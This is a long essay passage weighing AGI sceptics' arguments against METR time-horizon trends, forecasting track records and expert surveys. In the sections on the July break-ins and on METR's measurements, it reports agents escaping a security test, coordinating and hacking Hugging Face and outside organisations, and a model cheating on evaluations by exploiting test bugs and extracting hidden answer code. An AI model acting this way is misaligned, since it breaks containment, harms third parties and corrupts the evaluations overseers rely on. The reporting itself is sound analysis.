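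The same news can therefore count against one sceptic's view but not another's. If a model proves a famous conjecture, that is evidence against the claim that models can't reason, but not against a prediction of slow adoption.

### LeCun on predicting consequences

Yann LeCun finds language models useful but doesn't expect them to lead to real intelligence, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He pioneered the neural networks that transformed image recognition, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving to found a company, AMI.

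LeCun thinks that to act, a machine needs a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. People have this kind of knowledge. Someone carrying a full cup knows roughly what will happen if she turns sharply, so she doesn't have to spill it to find out. Language models learn to predict the next word instead. LeCun said in Seoul in October that this works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is far less predictable, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). No model could predict the movement of every leaf in a video of a tree, for example. AMI's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns from observation to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, which omits such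 details.

LeCun also compares the text a large language model trains on with what a young child sees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported at the end of November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly words) of about three bytes each, which is nearly all the public text on the internet and totals less than 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerve carries two megabytes a second, has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training on text will never be enough to reach human-level AI.

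LeCun's arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one second of a child's view of the kitchen is almost identical to the next. Children who are blind from birth get no visual data and still become generally intelligent, so the volume of visual input can't be decisive. LeCun could reply that they learn about the world by touching it and moving around in it, which is a better argument than the calculation. The leading models don't learn only from text, either. According to R&D World, Brockman described systems that also handle speech and images, and that try out ideas and learn from their mistakes during training.

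GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions. With its memory adapter, Astra needed about half as many moves as the human baseline, and a player that couldn't predict what its moves would do would waste some finding out. LeCun could answer that he had already made an exception for predictable worlds such as a small grid with fixed rules. That's fair, but it makes his claim narrower than the one he made in Seoul, where he said that a system needs to be able to predict the consequences of its actions to act in "the real world or the digital world".

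An older argument of his has aged worse. In talks in 2023 he supposed that each word a model writes has some chance e of taking the answer off track. An answer of n words then stays on track with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

so with an error rate of 1%, a 500-word answer would come out right less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models that reason at length do catch some of their own mistakes, and they now complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours. The formula would make that almost impossible unless the error rate were tiny.

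### Marcus on reliability and abstraction

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In a keynote in London in October 2025, he mentioned models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when he wanted three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill anyone who followed them.

Marcus has long proposed solving this problem by combining learned networks with explicit, abstract rules, a design known as neurosymbolic AI. An ordinary computer program for adding two numbers contains a general rule that works for any pair, including pairs nobody has ever added. A network that learned addition from examples isn't guaranteed to work for every pair.

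In an interview published on 7 November 2026, he said that companies have been doing this since late 2023 and won't admit it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) explains what he means. The harness around an agent is conventional code that manages its permissions, tools and memory. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code, and university researchers estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

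That percentage is weaker support for Marcus than it sounds, because it compares one part of the harness with another. The published code didn't include the model, so the figure can't show how much of Claude Code's ability comes from the rules. A better test is to keep the model and change the code around it, as ARC Prize did with Astra. The adapter added 37 points, which supports Marcus, but Astra scored 62.7% without it. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, also gives Marcus some support. He writes that until 2025, a model left alone for ten steps would stray from the task, and it might declare a job finished without checking anything. He credits rules outside the model with correcting faults like these.

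Marcus may well be right about the design, but that complicates his scepticism about AGI. If companies have been building hybrids for three years, the flaws of pure language models no longer explain why AGI should be far away. He also has to argue that present hybrids are too crude, and he said something like this in April in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He called the neurosymbolic approach "just a starting point" and wanted a general system that could work out for itself what each occasion requires. He found Claude Code "genuinely impressive", but said it still made plenty of mistakes and was "obviously not AGI".

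Marcus's theory also risks being unfalsifiable. If he blames every failure on the network and credits every success to the rules around it, no result could count against the theory. He could avoid this by predicting which tasks a system with today's kind of harness will still fail.

He was more careful about OpenAI's large release of mathematical results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus wrote that the new system could be a real step toward AGI, or it could be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no generality, in a field where a computer can check the answers. He thought OpenAI had said too little about the procedure, the training and the failure rate for outsiders to tell which. That complaint seems fair, but it also means that sceptics have too little information to conclude that the results won't generalise.

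### Karpathy and Patel on learning at work

Andrej Karpathy says you couldn't yet employ an agent, though he doesn't think the method is hopeless. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast he said, for example, that you can't simply tell an agent something and expect it to remember. He also said that he learned from leading Tesla's self-driving software team how much work remains after a good demonstration, which only requires a system to work 90% of the time. Getting from there to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%.

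Patel has made the most detailed version of the memory argument. In a June 2025 essay, he imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at her first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next pupil, who has to play after only reading them. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. People improve a language model's work in roughly the same way, because the model's internal settings stay fixed after training, and what it picks up in a session is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it as text.

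According to Patel, people are valuable at work mostly because of what they learn there. A new employee may be little use for months, but she finds out what her boss wants and which of her own habits cause trouble. In a medical example from 80,000 Hours (2025), AI systems could already make an accurate diagnosis, but guiding a patient through six months of treatment, and responding as her needs change, is harder.

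An optimist can reply that an agent can keep notes, reread them in seconds and hand them to a thousand copies of itself, which no employee can do. Whether this makes up for the missing kind of learning depends on the job. Most of what matters in a programming project is in the files, but a manager's knowledge of which colleague to ring about a late delivery may not be written down anywhere.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, nearly agrees with Patel about the facts. In November 2026 Wang argued that the remaining gaps between models and the best humans were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence, as Raj reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). Much of what Patel's new employee learns is this kind of know-how. Wang sees the lack of it as a practical problem that companies will soon solve, while Patel sees the models' inability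 to learn it as their main flaw.

### Two research questions

Research is a good test of this dispute because it requires judging which results are worth having, as well as good engineering. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions from unpublished papers, so they couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way.

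Two cases can't establish a failure rate. Even if these authors would accept 70% of such agents' work, they would reject two pieces in a row 9% of the time. They had also spent months on the same questions themselves, and might have judged a human stranger's answers harshly too. Still, the agents completed the engineering but produced unacceptable research, as Karpathy and Patel would have led one to expect. This doesn't prove that the agents lacked only on-the-job learning, since poor scientific taste would produce the same result.

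### The break-ins of July

Other agents did more than anyone had asked. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked several outside organisations during tests.

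Elon Musk cited incidents like these as signs that AI had reached the "singularity", the point beyond which people can no longer predict or control it. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the incidents on incompetence, saying the companies hadn't isolated the agents properly. Marcus said in the same article that the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have happened if OpenAI's ordinary safety filters had been in place.

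Both are probably right about the cause, and their explanation is a good answer to Musk, but it does little to show whether agents can carry out long plans. Weak security explains how the agents got in, but they still had to find a target and complete the attack once inside. Crowcroft's other remark is more relevant to their abilities. He looked at Anthropic's logs and saw tedious automation of the sort that unskilled hackers use. If he is right, the agents needed persistence more than ingenuity.

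Even so, agents had lacked persistence before. Only a year or so earlier, the columnist had watched models lose their way within ten steps. What happened in July counts against the claim that agents can't keep going without supervision. It doesn't count against Patel's argument, because none of those agents needed to be better at its job after six months than in its first week.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

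Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will matter about as much as electricity and spread about as gradually. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, which took decades.

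On this view, similar obstacles slow the adoption of AI, and a better model removes few of them. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model still has to decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and convince its regulator. Sarma and colleagues add that firms often lose output at first, because reorganising takes time and money before it brings benefits, and that workers or the public may resist.

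Some evidence from software fits the sceptics' view. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to an account MIT Sloan published in September 2026.

A bottleneck could produce such a gap even if the AI's code was excellent. Suppose that coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), and that nothing else speeds up. Releases then rise by a factor of

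1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

which is 1.3 when s is about 36%. So if programmers spent a bit over a third of their effort on writing code, and the rest on deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it, the two figures would fit together. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

The real study may not work like that. Its figure of "up to" 180% is the top of a range, and it measures extra activity, which isn't the same as extra speed. The gap could also mean that much of the new code was worth little, which would count against the models themselves. The flat downloads don't show whether the code was good, since people can ignore good software too.

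Large firms have taken up agents fairly quickly. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, no higher than a year earlier. That doesn't look like an economy with a new supply of workers, although profit is an imprecise measure. Competition can force firms to pass the benefits on to customers, and firms that started this year may have seen only the costs so far.

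The usual reply is that slow adoption isn't evidence about capability, just as a cure is still a cure before it is approved. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since their claim is about effects and they don't regard AGI as a useful milestone. Their argument is relevant to the date of AGI only for someone who counts deployment as part of the threshold.

Patel argued in December 2025 that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for missing abilities. His reasoning is that companies hire strangers all the time without reorganising their work, and a machine that could really learn a job like a person would be easier to take on, because it could read every company document on its first morning. If he's right, slow adoption is evidence of limited capability. That evidence is weak in hospitals, where the law would delay even a perfect system, and stronger in software firms, which can start using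 a tool the day it comes out.

### Which predictions have failed

The clearest failures are in mathematics. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week before, although Claude had made progress on a related problem. Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three months later, Levent Alpöge published a proof. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced "full confidence" in it, Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

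Longer-range forecasts also did badly. In 2025, the most doubtful quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving, by 2040, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that include the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has officially settled the forecasting question, and much depends on how it treats human help. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, changed his mind earlier. After Claude solved a problem he had worked on for weeks, he cheerfully wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

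Another August judgement is harder to assess. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, wrote that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The November proof makes that claim look wrong, but an experienced mathematician was involved. Alpöge said that he steered the research toward a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end, as reported in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof shows what the two could do together, but not that Claude would have chosen the approach itself.

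Lean also lends some support to Marcus's case for combining neural networks with symbolic AI. Its checker is traditional symbolic software with explicit rules, so the year's most celebrated result came from a neural network and a symbolic program working together. If that counts as a success for his approach, he has one less reason to expect AGI to take a long time.

As optimists point out, AI systems keep overcoming barriers that people predicted would stop them, but mostly on tasks where answers are easy to check. That record is good evidence that they will overcome the next barrier of this kind, and weaker evidence that they will be able to raise a child or run a sales team.

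LeCun's favourite examples still stand. On 22 November, when Musk said the proof meant superintelligence had arrived, LeCun answered that we still lack level-5 autonomous driving, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, he wrote, while Musk has billions of hours of driving data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collects some replies. One person objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, which is true, but those cars fall short of level 5. Another pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun could agree, because he thinks machines lack those years of living in the world.

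Most definitions of AGI don't cover driving or robots, though, so he could be right about both for another 20 years and still be wrong about AGI. Patel's claim is a stronger argument against AGI having arrived, because nearly every definition covers office work. None of the 2026 results described here shows a model learning an ordinary job over months the way a person would.

LeCun, like Marcus, has something to lose by conceding, since he reportedly raised $1 billion for a company that depends on his being right.

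### The dates they name

| Who | What the date is for | Date named | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", possibly much longer | 2024 |
| Karpathy | Agents that could work as employees | About a decade | October 2025 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032, at even odds | June 2025 |
| Marcus | None | No date; AGI may be the wrong goal for now | October 2025 |
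| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation of the economy and society | Decades | April 2025 |

LeCun spoke of a "huge gap" in October 2026 but gave no new date for closing it. Patel wrote in December 2025 that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, which is roughly consistent with his earlier estimate of 2032.

LeCun, Karpathy and Patel, the three who date the abilities themselves, all give central guesses in the mid-2030s or earlier. None of them thinks AGI is "decades away" in the usual sense, although LeCun allows for a long delay. LEAP's experts used a more demanding definition when they gave 2050, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the three sceptics' arguments aren't enough to support 2050, because the sceptics themselves expect human-level machines at least a decade sooner.

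## How a date is drawn from a trend

LeCun, Karpathy and Patel reached their dates mostly by judgement. People who prefer to calculate a date usually start from METR's chart of time horizons, which measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart supports that conclusion only if the trend lasts and software tasks are a good guide to other work. Most of the disagreement about dates is over these two assumptions.

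### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits times spread over a wide range (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.

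Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

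*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes figures for GPT-5 on the original set of tasks that put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two points fix k at about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing one that takes a full working day. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute, but that figure is extrapolated from the curve rather than measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

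A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

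The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for models, while models can quickly do other things that would take a person extremely long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a later reanalysis of METR's data, finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well overall, though the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The measure is good enough to show a trend, but small differences between models mean little.

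### The series and its ceiling

Most of the figures below come from a revised set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
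| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to the chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates come from much the same data and differ because each is measured from a different starting year.

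The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Individual estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over 12.

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. By May, few were left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

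When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon it measured depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR published longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 110 days. This account is secondhand, and because the set of tasks changed, the jump from 16 hours to 40 may partly reflect the new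 tasks.

Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, gives a similar rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, and that Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule, those rates mean a doubling every 111 and 130 days. The index and the horizon aren't independent measures, because both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

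### Working out the date

Kwa, West and colleagues were the first to publish the method, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, as Hastings-Woodhouse later did. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend further, to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours.

A working year, about 2,000 hours, is a natural target for AGI, since a system that could finish a year-long project could presumably do most of what an employee does at a desk. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that takes about 1.7 years.

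The table shows how many years are needed from different starting points. Its slowest rate, 210 days, is the historical figure from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last row starts much lower, from Naam's estimate for real research tasks inside OpenAI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
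| 40 hours (Astra, as reported in November) | 5.6 | 1.4 years | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 16 hours (Mythos, 50% success) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 3.1 hours (Mythos, 80% success) | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks, 80% success) | 12.9 | 3.1 years | 4.6 | 7.4 |

Even the latest date, in the bottom right-hand corner, is early 2034. The LEAP experts gave 2050 as the date for AGI. If the horizon grew from Mythos's 16 hours and didn't reach a working year until 2050, it would double every 3.4 years, about six times slower than the slowest rate here. Starting from 16 minutes, it would double every 1.8 years, still about three times slower.

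On an exponential trend, an error in the starting point moves the projected date only a little. If METR's time horizons are ten times too long, reaching the target takes another 3.3 doublings, which is less than a year at the fast rate and about two years at the slow one. Raising the target from one working year to ten adds the same delay. A forecaster who expects AGI decades from now therefore can't justify that date just by arguing that today's horizon is overestimated. Either the trend has to slow down a great deal, or AI that can complete long software tasks has to still be well short of AGI.

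*The Customer Is the Builder* says its dates are extrapolations that assume the trend continues, not a forecast that AI will replace products. Its uncertainty bands leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

### Reasons the trend might slow

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It didn't use an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until growth slows. The data therefore can't show whether growth will level off, so people have to look at what drives it.

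Computing power is one driver of the trend. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards correct answers. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9% to the total cost of a training run if it starts at 1% of that cost, but 450% if it starts at half. Even so, the current pace suggests AGI in about three years, according to the same post.

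This argument is plausible, but so far nobody has clearly seen the slowdown. The 110 days reported in November is slower than 89, but a change of tasks could easily explain the difference. During its investigation of Anthropic, METR found no evidence that computing power, data or a shortage of new ideas would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. A 12-month outlook also wouldn't show a limit that first matters in 2029.

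### AI that speeds up AI research

Other forecasters expect the trend to steepen, because AI now helps to build the next AI. Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

months in total. If AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder, g is below 1. With T at four months and g at 0.9, the seven doublings to a working year take 21 months, compared with 28 if the pace stays constant. At that rate any number of doublings would fit into 40 months, which is the mathematical version of an intelligence explosion. If research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up, g is above 1. At 1.1, the seven doublings take 38 months. To make them take 24 years, each doubling would have to take nearly 80% longer than the last.

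The best evidence so far comes from METR, whose researchers examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of it.

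There are other explanations, though. METR says the earlier period may have been unusually slow and an index of easily checked tasks could overstate real improvement. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Employees have claimed in polls to work up to 12 times faster, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

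Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much".

Even a real doubling of speed doesn't settle whether g is below 1. If AI doubles the pace once and gives no further help, the seven doublings take half as long, but there is no explosion. The loop sustains itself only if each new generation speeds up research again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. METR has measured one acceleration, and estimating g with any confidence would require several in a row.

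After the report, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that it seemed the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

### From software tasks to AGI

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human testers know as little about the project as a new hire would, so an experienced employee gets much more done in eight hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. And most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged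 the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

These are good reasons to expect a shorter horizon in ordinary work, but a shorter horizon alone delays the date by only a few years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. If the horizon for some ability is 1,000 times shorter than the horizon for software but grows at the same rate, it is about ten doublings behind, or between two and a half and six years.

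A sceptic therefore needs evidence that other abilities improve more slowly, or hardly at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some. Epoch found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Records of real work inside AI companies are even more relevant. Naam used them to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The capabilities index implies horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend predicts.

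The same records support the optimists more at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

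Part of the explanation may be that the most reliable tasks are short, and failures on short tasks often have little to do with ability. A researcher may give an ambiguous instruction, or a tool may break. Naam adjusts for such failures and says his conclusions still hold. OpenAI warns, however, that employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could account for some of the gain. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

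METR's November tests included work that depends on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Nobody can extend a trend from a score of zero. The score might stay there for 20 years or rise with the next model, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. Tasks like these give someone who expects AGI in 2050 the most room to disagree with the table.

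### How earlier forecasts fared

Several forecasts can now be checked, and the cautious ones did badly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and domain experts put it at 8.6%. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Even a good forecaster will sometimes see an event with a 2.3% chance happen, but the LEAP experts then also underestimated progress. By May, Mythos had nearly reached the 80% horizon they expected at the end of 2026.

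Even people who follow METR's chart closely have guessed too low. At the start of 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. If the report of a 40-hour horizon for Astra is right, it reached the top of her range a month before the end of the year.

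Predictions of fast progress have also been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR was then using. One commenter on tdo's post read the *AI 2027* chart as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos had an 80% horizon of only about three hours the following spring.

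When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s early predictions, it put actual progress at about 65–75% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after its publication in April 2025, would instead take 40 to 46 months and happen in late 2028 or early 2029. An error of about a year is small compared with the gap between 2027 and 2050. thezvi considers METR's finding at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be slower than forecast on benchmarks but faster on research speed, so the overall grade depends on what the grader measures.

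People who hailed earlier models as AGI, such as Agüera y Arcas and Huang, leave a much less useful record. Neither of their claims implied that the economy would change overnight, so the fact that it didn't doesn't refute them. Brockman came closer to making a prediction at Astra's launch. Live Science reported him as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and we can check in 2028 whether they do.

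Most of the forecasts that can now be checked were about how fast scores would rise over a year or two. Cautious forecasters have repeatedly been wrong about this, which is a good reason to distrust them when they say that progress on checkable tasks is about to slow. But it is little reason to doubt someone like Sayash Kapoor, who wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. He questions whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to everything else, and a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly for ten years and still be wrong about that.

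## How survey questions produce their dates

Surveys of experts regularly produce dates like 2050, which are hard to get from METR's chart. Their results are the main support for the claim that AGI is decades away. Whoever runs a survey has to decide whom to invite, which event to describe, whether to ask for a year or a probability, and how to combine hundreds of answers into one date. Some of these decisions can move the date by decades.

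### The AI Impacts series

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe polling researchers in 2012 and 2013, long before ChatGPT, about high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050.

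AI Impacts began its own series in 2016 with a much harder threshold. In its surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The years below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%. Figures for the latest survey, published in September 2026, are from the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026).

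| Survey taken | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labor | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 | About 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey.)

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation, but a change in who was surveyed may also account for some of the shift. In 2022, AI Impacts invited recent authors from two machine-learning conferences, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it invited authors from six conferences and journals. The questions stayed almost the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert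 Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

AI Impacts treats a 2019 survey by another team as mostly not comparable because that team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The team asked when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is much easier than beating workers at every task, so it should happen sooner, but the respondents' combined forecast was 2060, about the same as for the harder version.

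### From three answers to one year

AI Impacts asks some respondents how many years it will be until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the others for the chance that HLMI will arrive within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years.

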